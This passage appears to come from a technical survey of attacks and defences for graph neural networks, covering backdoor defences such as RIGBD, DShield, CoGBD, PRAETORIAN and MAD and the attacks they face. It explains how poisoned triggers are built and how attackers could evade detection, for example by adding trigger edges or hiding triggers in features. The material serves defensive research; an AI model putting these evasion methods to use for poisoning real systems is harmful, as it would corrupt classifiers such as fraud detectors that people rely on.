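Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs from their attacks as a first test for new defences that takes little computation. If a new model does badly on any of them, it is not robust. *GPromptShield* (2026), a defence for graph prompt tuning (adapting a trained GNN to a new task through a small trainable addition), uses this collection of about 2,700 graphs. The collection is a stricter test than edge changes made to attack a plain GCN, but passing it is only weak evidence of robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that SVD-GCN would have passed in part if the collection had not included the graphs made to attack it. In 15 of the 16 cases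 they compared, the attack made for a particular model did more damage than any attack made for another model.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, by contrast, leaves out attacks tailored to each defence, on the grounds that in practice neither side knows the other's method. GNNGuard does very well under these conditions. When PRBCD could change one edge for each target in Cora, it made an undefended GCN misclassify 32.1% of the targets it had previously labelled correctly. With GNNGuard, the figure was 8.1%. On Citeseer, the figures were 34.5% and 3.1%. A single edge chosen to attack an undefended model will often join dissimilar nodes, which is the case GNNGuard handles best.

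The benchmark's figures are useful for judging a defence against attackers who know nothing about it, and the adaptive figures are useful for judging it against attackers who design their attacks around it. Attackers can sometimes guess a simple and popular defence, as the designers of TDGIA did with the link-count filters from the KDD contest. For a fraud detector that faces the same determined opponents every day, the adaptive figures are the safer guide.

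Some new defences are still published without adaptive tests, including *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Like GNNGuard, GJDNet compares the features of neighbours, but it first projects them into several smaller spaces and compares them separately in each, so a false neighbour may affect only some of the spaces. It drops neighbours whose similarity is unusually low or high for the neighbourhood. It also draws a sphere around each class in the space of final representations, and can refuse to label a node that falls outside every sphere.

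Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against Nettack, random edge changes and a global attack called Min-Max. When Min-Max changed 25% of the edges in Cora, GJDNet's accuracy was 77.7% and a GCN's was 73.9%. GJDNet was already 2.4 points ahead on the clean graph, so less than half of the 3.8-point gap is due to better resistance to the attack. On Pubmed under the same attack, GJDNet reached 68.0%, while SimPGCN, an older method that also links nodes with similar features, reached 77.1%.

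The comparison includes Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and RGCN, which adaptive attacks had already weakened, but neither GNNGuard nor SoftMedian. An attacker who knew about GJDNet's filter could look for harmful neighbours with a typical level of similarity, and the reported results do not measure how well GJDNet would withstand this. AGNNCert and PGNNCert avoid this problem by providing certificates that cover every possible change within a stated budget.

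## RIGBD: finding backdoored nodes by dropping edges at random

Like GNNGuard, the first defences against graph backdoors assumed that a false neighbour usually looks different from a real one. The simplest, which Dai and colleagues called Prune, removes edges between dissimilar nodes. A poisoned node keeps its false label after losing its trigger, so a second version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted edge. On OGB-Arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, Prune lowered the ASR of SBA-Gen, a variant of the early SBA attack, from 70.8% to 31.2%, and Prune+LD lowered it to 15.3%.

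Neither Prune nor Prune+LD stops UGBA, because its triggers resemble the nodes they attach to and the filter deletes real edges instead. On Cora, UGBA's ASR was 97.0% without a defence, 98.9% with Prune and 95.3% with Prune+LD. The small rise under Prune may be noise, but losing real neighbours can also strengthen a trigger, because fewer ordinary messages dilute it. Against GNNGuard, UGBA reached an ASR of 96.9% on OGB-Arxiv. Pruning also lowered accuracy on clean graphs by about three percentage points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-Arxiv, though not on Pubmed.

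Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, counted how many triggers such filters catch. On Cora, pruning found all of GTA's trigger nodes, 90% of DPGBA's and none of UGBA's. Outlier detection found all of GTA's and UGBA's but none of DPGBA's, because DPGBA trains its triggers to resemble typical nodes. Both filters also flagged many clean nodes. Against GTA, fewer than 1% of the nodes that pruning flagged were triggers. Using both filters would help against these three attacks, but an attacker could train a generator to evade both.

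Outlier detection also has to run at test time. Zhang and Dai removed outliers both before training and before each prediction, and GTA's ASR on Cora fell to 0%. Liu and colleagues removed them only before training, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

### The algorithm

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents RIGBD, a defence that works without information about what a trigger looks like. It relies on the fact that a trigger made of extra nodes can influence its target only through an edge. If the backdoor works, the prediction for a poisoned node should change sharply when that edge is removed, however ordinary the trigger's features are.

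The defender starts with a graph that may be poisoned and does not know which nodes the attacker changed or which class is the target. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a GNN on the graph as usual, which also teaches it the backdoor.
2. Delete each edge at random with a fixed probability, predict the label of every node on what remains, and repeat this many times with new random deletions.
3. Measure how much each node's predictions differ from its prediction on the full graph, and flag the nodes with the largest differences.
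4. Infer the target class from the labels of the flagged nodes. The attacker gave all poisoned nodes the same label, so one class should dominate.
5. Train again, with the usual loss for the other nodes, while lowering the model's confidence in the target class for the flagged ones.

Dropping edges at random takes much less computation than testing them one at a time, which would require more than a million separate tests on OGB-Arxiv. Each random round tests every node at once.

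Zhang and colleagues call the measure in step 3 prediction variance, but it is a sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_v,\ p_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $p_v$ holds the class probabilities for node $v$ on the full graph, $p_v^{(k)}$ holds those from round $k$, and $K$ is the number of rounds. For step 5, we can write the loss as

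$$L = -\sum_{v \notin S} \log p_v(y_v) + \sum_{v \in S} \log p_v(t)$$

where $S$ is the set of flagged nodes, $y_v$ is the given label of node $v$, and $t$ is the inferred target class. The first sum rewards the model for predicting the given labels. The second penalises it for predicting $t$ on flagged nodes.

The triggers stay in the graph during this second round of training, so the model learns to stop associating them with the target class. RIGBD can therefore work even if step 3 misses some poisoned nodes, as long as their triggers are similar to those on the nodes it finds.

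### Why a trigger edge stands out

We can apply the test to the backdoored classifier from the first section. The fake account's score is 1 minus 8 times the share of trigger nodes in its neighbourhood, which includes the account itself, and a negative score means "genuine". With two ordinary neighbours and one trigger node, the score is −1.

Suppose we drop each of the three edges with probability 1/2. If the trigger's edge remains, the score is −1 with both ordinary neighbours, about −1.7 with one and −3 with none, so the label is always "genuine". If the trigger's edge is dropped, the score is 1 and the label is "fake". The prediction flips in half the rounds. If we record "genuine" as 1 and "fake" as 0, the variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, the highest possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

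An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by attaching it with more edges. With three trigger nodes linked to the account, any one of them is enough to keep the label at "genuine", so all three edges must vanish together before the label flips. That happens in one round in eight. In general, if the defender drops each edge with probability $\beta$ and the trigger has $m$ edges, each sufficient alone, the variance is

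$$\beta^m\,(1-\beta^m)$$

| Trigger edges | Share of rounds in which the label flips | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.11 |

The number of rounds also matters more. Over 20 rounds, the chance of never dropping a node's only trigger edge is about one in a million, but with three trigger edges, the chance of never dropping all three in the same round is about 7%. The defender could drop 80% of the edges instead of half, which brings the variance for three edges back to 0.25 but also removes most of the real neighbours that clean nodes depend on.

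Some clean nodes look just like poisoned ones in this test. Suppose a spammer has a slightly genuine-looking profile (−0.5) and three fake friends (+1 each). The simple classifier that averages one feature gets a mean of 0.625 and correctly labels the account as fake. The label flips only if all three edges disappear, so the variance is 0.11, the same as for a trigger with three edges. A clean node whose label depends on a single neighbour can have a variance of 0.25.

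KL divergence is useful here because it also measures how far the probabilities move. If a backdoored model assigns 99% probability to "genuine" with the trigger and 99% to "fake" without it, each flip adds about 4.5 to the node's score. A clean node whose top class falls from 90% to 80% gains only about 0.04. Even with three trigger edges, the poisoned node averages about 0.56 per round, more than ten times the clean node's 0.04. The test is least reliable for clean nodes whose very confident predictions depend on only one or two neighbours.

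### The theory behind the test

Zhang and colleagues also showed theoretically that random edge dropping can tell poisoned nodes from clean ones, under assumptions about the graph. The basic reasoning is easiest to see for one feature and a plain average. Suppose the values of a clean node's neighbours are independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ that depends on the node's class, and all values lie between $-B$ and $B$. If $n$ neighbours remain after a round of dropping, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far their mean $\bar{x}$ is likely to be from $\mu$:

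$$P\big(|\bar{x}-\mu| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n t^2}{2B^2}\right)$$

The more neighbours a clean node keeps, the less its average moves from round to round. If a poisoned node's trigger is strong enough to determine the label alone, the node's representation lies on the target class's side of the decision boundary while the trigger edge is present and moves back when the edge is dropped. A threshold between the usual movement of clean nodes and this jump separates the two groups.

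For nodes with few links, the bound does little to rule out false alarms. An average node in Cora has about four neighbours, so about two remain when half the edges are dropped. With $B = 1$ and $t = 1$, the bound is 0.74. In OGB-Arxiv, where about seven of 14 neighbours remain, it is 0.06. These are worst-case figures, and real nodes are often more stable. But the independence assumption fails in real graphs, where one unusual neighbour may be linked to several others like it.

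The reasoning also assumes that the trigger acts through edges the defender can drop. This assumption is false when the trigger is hidden in a node's own features, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* shows that RIGBD does not work in that case.

### Results, and two outside tests that disagree

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on real-world graphs, RIGBD identified poisoned nodes, greatly reduced the ASR and maintained clean accuracy against attacks with different kinds of triggers. This is its main advance over Prune and outlier detection. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* proposes a competing method, but its experiments support the result for triggers made of extra nodes, with RIGBD keeping the ASR below 15% on every dataset.

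Liu and colleagues, who propose a competing defence, tested RIGBD with the attack settings from each attack's original paper and got much more uneven results. The table shows their results on the three datasets for which they also measured detection.

| Attack | Dataset | Triggers found | Flagged items that were triggers | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 0% | 0% | 99.6% | 75.9% |
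| GTA | Citeseer | 100% | 1.5% | 0% | 19.6% |
| GTA | Pubmed | 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| UGBA | Cora | 10% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 78.1% |
| UGBA | Citeseer | 90% | 100% | 0% | 65.1% |
| UGBA | Pubmed | 0% | 0% | 97.0% | 76.7% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 100% | 1.8% | 0% | 1.9% |
| DPGBA | Citeseer | 100% | 1.5% | 0% | 6.6% |
| DPGBA | Pubmed | 100% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

RIGBD's failures closely tracked errors in its detection step. In the two cases where it found no triggers, the backdoor survived almost intact. In the five cases where nearly everything it flagged was clean, both the ASR and the accuracy fell to almost nothing. The low ASR there doesn't show that the defence worked, since a model that gets nearly every label wrong can also avoid the target class. The defence worked in the other two cases, and on Cora it needed to find only one in ten of UGBA's triggers.

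These figures probably understate what RIGBD can do. Random guessing would get about a third of the labels right on Pubmed, and lowering the confidence in one class should not ruin predictions for the other two. An accuracy of 1.9% therefore suggests a problem with the settings or the retraining in this test. Still, the defender must choose a threshold without knowing how many nodes the attacker poisoned, and the results show how much damage a bad choice can do.

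Liu and colleagues also tested a version that was given the exact set of poisoned nodes. Its ASR was at most 1.7% across four attacks and six datasets, and its clean accuracy was usually close to that of the undefended model. So the retraining step removes the backdoor when it has the right nodes, and the weak point is finding them.

### Leaving the target class is not the same as recovering

Retraining is limited even when detection is perfect, because the defender knows that a flagged node's label is false but not which label is true. The loss trains the model to avoid the target class when a trigger is present, but gives no direct information about which class to choose instead.

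Liu and colleagues therefore measured a recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes that get back the prediction they had before the attack. They derived what to expect if the trigger dominates the node's features, the labels are evenly spread and retraining pushes nodes equally towards all other classes:

$$E[\text{recovery rate}] = \frac{1-\rho}{C-1}$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that the model would have assigned to the target class anyway. Each of the other nodes, a share of $1-\rho$, has one chance in $C-1$ of being assigned to the right class. With seven equally common classes, as in an idealised Cora, the rate is 1/7, or about 14%. The version of RIGBD with perfect detection had a rate of 15.9% on Cora under both GTA and UGBA, close to the prediction.

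On OGB-Arxiv, which has 40 classes, the formula predicts a rate of 2.5%. The actual rate was close to that under UGBA (2.2%) but much higher under GTA (36.5%) and DPGBA (48.6%). The trigger probably did not dominate in the last two cases, so the node's own features and real neighbours still helped the model find the right class.

How much this matters depends on the task. A fraud detector often has only two labels, so a fraudulent account that is no longer classified as "genuine" gets its correct label back. But if the model learns from the same retraining that a trigger means "not genuine", an attacker could attach that trigger to an honest account to get it flagged as fraudulent.

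The Flickr results for DPGBA suggest that this can happen. SimGuard, the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, restored 99.8% of the attacked nodes to their earlier predictions. Its ASR was still 86.1%, probably because the model already assigned most of these nodes to the target class before the attack. RIGBD with perfect detection had a far lower ASR, 0.1%, but a recovery rate of only 9.3%, so it seems to have moved many nodes out of the class where an unattacked model would have put them.

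SimGuard avoids the problem by removing the triggers themselves, both in training and at test time. It relies on a flaw in current trigger generators, which tend to produce nearly the same trigger for every target. On Cora, almost all triggers from GTA and DPGBA had the same features, apart from their length. SimGuard looks for dense clusters of similar nodes with similar numbers of links, then trains a detector to recognise such nodes in new data. Its recovery rate was above 95% in every test. A future attack might produce more varied triggers, but Liu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and concluded that this would be difficult.

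### What RIGBD takes from work on edge robustness

Randomised smoothing makes predictions more stable against edge manipulation by predicting on many randomly altered copies of the graph and taking a majority vote. RIGBD uses the same kind of random changes, but only to find training nodes with unstable predictions.

Voting alone would not reliably remove a backdoor. If we drop half the edges, a trigger with one edge survives in about half the copies, so the vote is close to a tie. With three edges, at least one survives in seven copies out of eight, so the target class wins easily. The defender could drop more edges, but clean nodes would then lose more neighbours too. RIGBD needs the random copies only during training and then predicts on the full graph.

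For the same reason, it does not protect against an attacker who changes edges or injects nodes only at test time. The training graph is clean in that case, so there are no poisoned nodes to find and no target class to infer. The retrained model is still an ordinary GNN that averages over whatever neighbours a node has. If the threshold flags some clean nodes anyway, retraining may lower accuracy for no benefit.

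Poisoning with false edges also differs from planting a backdoor because an attack such as Metattack does not give the nodes it affects a common false label. Dropping edges may reveal that some nodes are unstable, but their labels can be correct and belong to many classes. Teaching the model to avoid one of those classes would neither undo the damage nor remove the false edges.

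## DShield and CoGBD: covering several kinds of backdoor

RIGBD finds poisoned nodes by checking whether their predictions change when it removes edges. Two kinds of backdoor can escape this check. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned nodes really belong to the target class, so they keep their label without the trigger. In a feature-based attack, the trigger is in the node's own features, and no edge carries it. DShield, MAD, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN, four defences from 2025 and 2026, each cover at least one of these cases.

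### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are normally dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker gives the poisoned nodes false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training nodes that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. To pass off fake accounts as genuine, this attacker would add the trigger to genuine accounts and hope the model learns to associate it with the label "genuine".

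Zhang, Ma and Dai, in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2027), argue that this is the more realistic threat. Their example is Twitter, which keeps its labels for fake accounts in a well-protected internal system. Dai's earlier paper on UGBA defended the dirty-label setting by arguing that many labels come from user reports. Which setting is realistic therefore depends on where a platform gets its labels.

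Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because a correctly labelled node's own features and neighbours already explain its label, so the model is less likely to learn the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai adapted three older attacks to leave labels unchanged and poisoned 100 nodes in Pubmed. The ASR was 38.4% for GTA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 71.1% for UGBA, and poisoning 300 nodes raised each rate by less than half a percentage point. Their own attack, BA-Logic, poisons nodes in the target class that a clean model classifies with low confidence, because their features and neighbours are weaker evidence for the label. It also trains the trigger to influence the prediction more than the node's real neighbours do.

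The small graph from the first section shows why RIGBD has trouble here. Suppose an honest account and its two neighbours have the value −1, and the attacker attaches a trigger node with the features (1, 1). The backdoored classifier's score is −0.5 − 8 × 1/4 = −2.5 with the trigger and −1 without it. The label is "genuine" in both cases, so dropping the edge reveals very little.

### DShield: one model trained with the labels, one without

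*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is based on two observations about poisoned nodes. In dirty-label attacks, there is "semantic drift": a model trained on the false labels places poisoned nodes close to real members of the target class, but a model trained without labels places them far away. In clean-label attacks, there is "attribute over-emphasis": the backdoored model relies too heavily on the features that the attacker altered, so the poisoned nodes have unusually similar sets of important features.

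DShield uses both observations, because the defender does not know which kind of attack to expect:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the suspect graph and its labels. This model learns the backdoor.
2. Train a second, self-supervised model, which has no labels to predict. It sees two altered copies of the graph, each with some edges and features missing. It learns to give a node similar representations in both copies, and to reconstruct the node's features from a partly masked representation.
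3. For each label, measure the distances between the nodes with that label in both models.
4. For each node, find the features that push the first model towards the node's label, and measure how much nodes with the same label differ in them.
5. Combine the results of steps 3 and 4 and group the nodes of each label into clusters. Nodes outside the main cluster become suspects.
6. Look for a label whose suspects differ unusually strongly from its normal nodes, and treat it as the target class. Clear the suspects with other labels.
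7. Train a final model on the cleared nodes, while penalising it for predicting the target class on the remaining suspects.

For two nodes $i$ and $j$ with the same label, step 3 computes

$$D_s(i,j) = \max\big(D_{\text{ssl}}(i,j) - D_{\text{sl}}(i,j),\ 0\big)$$

where $D_{\text{ssl}}$ is their distance in the self-supervised model and $D_{\text{sl}}$ is their distance in the backdoored one. Suppose two honest accounts are 2 apart without labels and 1 apart with them, which gives a discrepancy of 1. A fake account with the false label "genuine" might be 9 away from an honest one without labels and 1 away with them. Its discrepancy of 8 makes it an outlier.

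False labels can still influence the second model indirectly, because DShield uses the backdoored model to decide which edges and features to spare when it makes the altered copies. The clustering step assumes that the attacker has poisoned fewer than half of the nodes with any one label.

Yu and colleagues tested DShield against 21 attacks: ten dirty-label and two clean-label attacks on node classification, five combined or adaptive attacks, and four on models that label whole graphs (a later section covers DShield's results on molecules). The table shows some of the best and worst results for a GCN.

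| Attack | Type | Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, Prune | ASR, DShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | Dirty-label | Cora | 97.5% | 54.5% | 1.3% |
| UGBA | Dirty-label | OGB-Arxiv | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0% |
| GCBA | Clean-label | Cora | 81.7% | 99.7% | 1.1% |
| PerCBA | Clean-label | Pubmed | 100% | 95.6% | 8.1% |
| SBA | Dirty-label | Pubmed | 62.8% | 53.0% | 35.9% |
| GB-FGSM | Dirty-label | OGB-Arxiv | 82.9% | 82.6% | 35.7% |

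Although the figure for SBA on Pubmed was 35.9%, there may have been little backdoor left to remove. In most of the combined and adaptive tests on Pubmed, a model trained on a graph without triggers still assigned 38–40% of the trigger-carrying nodes to the target class. This explanation does not work for GB-FGSM on OGB-Arxiv, where the corresponding figures were below 5%. GB-FGSM optimises its trigger node with gradients, and such a node may mislead even a clean model, much as an injected node does.

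Both discrepancies are necessary. Without the reconstruction part of step 2, UGBA's ASR on Cora rose to 63.8%, while GCBA's stayed near zero. Step 4 compresses the important features into a few dimensions before measuring distances. Without this compression, GCBA's ASR rose to 74.5%, while UGBA's stayed near zero.

Yu and colleagues also designed attacks specifically against DShield. One trains its trigger generator together with a self-supervised model, so that poisoned nodes stay close to the target class even without labels. On Cora, DShield cut this attack's ASR from 84.5% to 4.4%, but accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.9%. The attacker knows the method but not the defender's trained weights, so these are weaker tests than the white-box attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues ran against older defences.

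DShield usually lowers clean accuracy on Cora by a point or two, though under DPGBA the drop was about six points. It is also slower than simple filters. On OGB-Arxiv it took about 20 minutes, or three with faster clustering software, while Prune took less than four seconds.

### SPEAR: a trigger with no edge to drop

SPEAR, a 2025 attack, alters node features but leaves every link in place. According to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, the attacker first finds the features that most affect predictions across the whole graph, then writes a trigger into those features of the chosen nodes. In that paper's tests, the trigger occupied 2% of a node's features, with a minimum of five, which is about 29 of Cora's 1,433 features and five of OGB-Arxiv's 128.

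In the small graph, this attacker would set the fake account's own second feature to 1 instead of attaching a new account. With two ordinary neighbours, the account scores 1 − 8 × 1/3, or about −1.7, and passes as genuine. The score falls to −3 if RIGBD drops one edge and to −7 if it drops both, so the label never flips. On real data, too, dropping edges around SPEAR's poisoned nodes changed predictions no more than it did around clean nodes.

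### CoGBD: nodes that do not fit their neighbourhood

CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), which *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* introduces, is meant to catch triggers in both extra nodes and features. It relies on the idea that either kind makes a node less like its surroundings. The paper measures this with feature-based homophily:

$$H_{\text{feat}}(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

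$x_v$ holds the features of node $v$, $N(v)$ is its set of neighbours, AGGR combines their features, for instance by averaging, and sim is a similarity measure such as cosine. On OGB-Arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81 and SPEAR's poisoned nodes 0.09, but on Flickr the averages were nearly the same, at 0.32 and 0.31.

The paper also gives a proof that any effective backdoor lowers this measure on average, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. For feature triggers, it assumes that moving a node towards the target class moves it away from its neighbours. For triggers made of extra nodes, it assumes the drop in similarity directly. The first assumption has little support in clean-label attacks, where the poisoned node's neighbours often already belong to the target class.

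CoGBD does not use the measure directly to find suspects. It trains a small GNN to compress each node and its neighbourhood, and then to reconstruct both. The error for node $i$ is

$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 + \alpha\,\|m_i - \hat{m}_i\|^2 + \beta\,\|x_i - \hat{m}_i\|^2$$

where $m_i$ holds the combined features of the neighbours, hats mark reconstructions, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first two terms are large for nodes or neighbourhoods that do not follow the graph's usual patterns. The third is large for nodes that differ from their reconstructed neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. On Flickr, this found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes, so the error must pick up something that the cosine misses. One possibility is the length of the feature vectors, which affects squared errors but not cosines.

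CoGBD treats a flagged node without a label as a possible trigger and removes its edges. It treats a flagged node with a label as possibly poisoned. On OGB-Arxiv, CoGBD flagged 3% of the training graph, or about 4,100 nodes. SPEAR had poisoned only 565, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes were clean.

The final training therefore gives each node a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right)$$

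Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score rises. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which contradicts the accompanying explanation and would make the most ordinary nodes the most suspicious.) The loss is

$$L = \sum_{i \in V_L} (1-s_i)^a\,\ell_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in V_S} s_i^{\,b}\,\ell_i$$

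where $V_L$ contains the labelled training nodes, $V_S$ the flagged ones among them, and $\ell_i$ is the usual loss on node $i$'s given label. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are fixed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\tau = 0.5$, a node with an average error scores 0.5, and a node two standard deviations above the average scores 0.98. If both exponents are 1, the model mostly ignores the second node's label in the first sum and learns to avoid that label in the second. These weights mainly protect accuracy. Without them, clean accuracy on OGB-Arxiv under GTA was 60.5% instead of 65.1%.

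The results against SPEAR are strong:

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, GNNGuard | ASR, RIGBD | ASR, CoGBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% | 70.1% | 90.0% | 7.3% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Flickr | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 0% | 44.3% | 43.6% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 96.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 0% | 66.9% | 67.2% |

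Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, CoGBD kept the ASR below 3% on all four datasets and never cost more than one point of accuracy.

One set of zero ASRs on Flickr is probably weak evidence that CoGBD works. When CoGBD used a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, its accuracy was 40.35% under all four attacks. Several defences in the tests by Yu and colleagues had exactly the same accuracy on Flickr. The most likely explanation is that these models give every node the most common label, which also makes the ASR zero if the target class is different.

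### PRAETORIAN and MAD

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRAETORIAN, which looks for influence instead of a poor fit. To change a node's label, a trigger must outweigh the node's real neighbours, so the attacker needs either many trigger nodes or a few very influential ones. PRAETORIAN has a score for each case. To detect many trigger nodes, it hides a node's features and tries to reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes tend to be easy to reconstruct because they follow a repeated pattern. To detect a few influential ones, it masks a node and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change.

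CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, while PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct. These criteria are compatible because a group of trigger nodes can be predictable from one another and still fit badly into the graph. PRAETORIAN hides a node and can use the rest of the trigger to reconstruct it, while CoGBD also checks whether the node resembles its neighbourhood.

Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN's average attack success rate was 0.55%, compared with 35.1% for GNNGuard, the next best. RIGBD averaged 55.4%, far higher than in the CoGBD tests, which adds to the conflicting evidence about how well it works. PRAETORIAN can also classify a graph as unattacked. On unpoisoned graphs it flagged about three nodes or fewer on average, whereas CoGBD always flags 3%.

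*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler defence, MAD (Multidimensional Anomaly Detection). MAD deletes nodes whose feature values vary unusually widely, edges whose endpoints have very different representations, and nodes whose predictions are suspiciously confident. With MAD, the ASR was at most 3.8% for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA. The older outlier detector did about as well against all of these except DPGBA, whose ASR on Cora was 93.9% with the outlier detector and 0.5% with MAD.

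MAD only deletes suspicious parts of the graph and doesn't train the model to resist the trigger. When Yang, Tang and colleagues tried deletion alone with the nodes PRAETORIAN had found, the average ASR was still 66.1%. The two papers may differ in whether they also filter the test graph. Outlier detection depends on that step too.

### Which attacks each paper ran

| Defence | Extra-node triggers with false labels | Clean-label attacks | Feature triggers with links intact | Several target classes | Attacks designed against the defence |
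|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DShield | SBA, GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and others | GCBA, PerCBA | GCBA, PerCBA | Yes | Yes |
| MAD | GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | Clean-label UGBA | None | No | No |
| CoGBD | GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | None | SPEAR | No | No |
| PRAETORIAN | SBA, GTA, UGBA, DPGBA | One-node versions of UGBA and DPGBA | None | Yes | Yes |

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* calls CoGBD the first universal defence because it handles both extra-node and feature triggers. DShield had stopped two feature-based attacks a year earlier, although both were clean-label. The CoGBD experiments do not include DShield. No paper in the table tested DShield, MAD or PRAETORIAN against SPEAR, or CoGBD against any clean-label attack. None of the four defences was tested against BA-Logic, which is designed to overcome the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks.

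In PRAETORIAN's adaptive tests, single-node clean-label triggers still had an ASR of up to 18.1%. An attacker who added many noisy trigger nodes to Cora could exceed 80%, though such large changes would be easy to notice.

None of the four papers tested edge manipulation or ordinary node injection. Like RIGBD, the defences that detect poisoned training nodes have nothing to detect if the attacker acts only at test time.

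### Graphs whose linked nodes differ

CoGBD's third error term treats a difference between a node and its neighbours as a sign of attack. In a payment network where fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers, that difference is normal for fraudsters. They could make up much of the flagged 3%, and the loss would then train the model not to classify them as fraudsters. CoGBD penalises whatever label a flagged node has, while RIGBD and DShield first infer a target class and penalise only that label.

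A trigger could even make a poisoned node look more normal by this measure. Suppose a fraudster with the value +1 has two honest neighbours with the value −1. In the CoGBD paper's proof, similarity is the node's value multiplied by its neighbours' mean, which is −1 here. If the attacker attaches a trigger node that resembles the fraudster, as UGBA does, the mean and the similarity both rise to −1/3.

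The defender could lower $\beta$ to reduce the third term's influence. The first two terms can adapt to graphs where linked nodes differ in a regular way, because the model learns whatever pattern is common. But on OGB-Arxiv, removing the third term raised DPGBA's ASR from 0.06% to 79.3%, so a $\beta$ low enough to tolerate legitimate differences between linked nodes may also miss triggers. The CoGBD experiments did not vary homophily, so they don't show how severe this trade-off is.

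PRAETORIAN should depend less on homophily, because a node can be predictable from its neighbours, or strongly influence them, without resembling them. But Yang, Tang and colleagues used the same four datasets, so this advantage is also untested.

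## RGMoE: how one model is built to resist all three attacks

RGMoE trains many small GNNs on the same graph, assuming that a given attack won't mislead all of them. It then trains a router to send attacked nodes to the GNNs that still work. The same approach applies to false edges, injected nodes and trigger nodes because all three reach a node through its neighbours. A trigger written into a node's own features is an exception because it leaves the node's links unchanged, as *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* points out.

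### Mixtures of experts on graphs

A mixture of experts is a model made of several sub-networks (the experts) and a router, also called a gate, that sets each expert's weight for a given input. In a sparse mixture, the router selects only a few experts per input, so the model can contain many experts without running them all.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Mixture of Experts*, brought this design to GNNs. They were interested in accuracy, not security. An ordinary GCN combines neighbours in the same way for every node, although some nodes may need information from further away than others. In their model, each expert is a message-passing layer with its own weights, and each node gets its own choice of experts. If we leave out the experts that look two steps away, a layer computes

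$$h'_v = \sigma\left(\sum_{o=1}^{N} G(h_v)_o \sum_{u \in N(v)} E_o(h_u)\right)$$

where $E_o$ is expert $o$, $N$ is the number of experts, $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of node $v$ and the node itself, and $G(h_v)_o$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $o$. The router calculates these weights in two steps:

$$Q(h_v) = h_v W_g + \epsilon \cdot \text{softplus}(h_v W_n), \qquad G(h_v) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{TopK}(Q(h_v), k)\big)$$

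The first step gives every expert a score and adds random noise $\epsilon$, whose size the model learns. The second step keeps the $k$ highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1. With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and $k = 2$, the first two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two don't run.

Routers trained this way tend to collapse, eventually sending all the nodes to the same few experts. This happens because an expert that gets slightly more nodes early on improves faster, so the router picks it even more often. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues added two balancing losses, both of which RGMoE uses. The first adds up the weights each expert receives over a batch of nodes and penalises the squared coefficient of variation of these totals, which is their variance divided by their squared mean. If three experts receive totals of 6, 3 and 0, the penalty is 6/9,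 or 0.67, and if they receive 3 each, it is zero. The second loss evens out how many nodes each expert handles.

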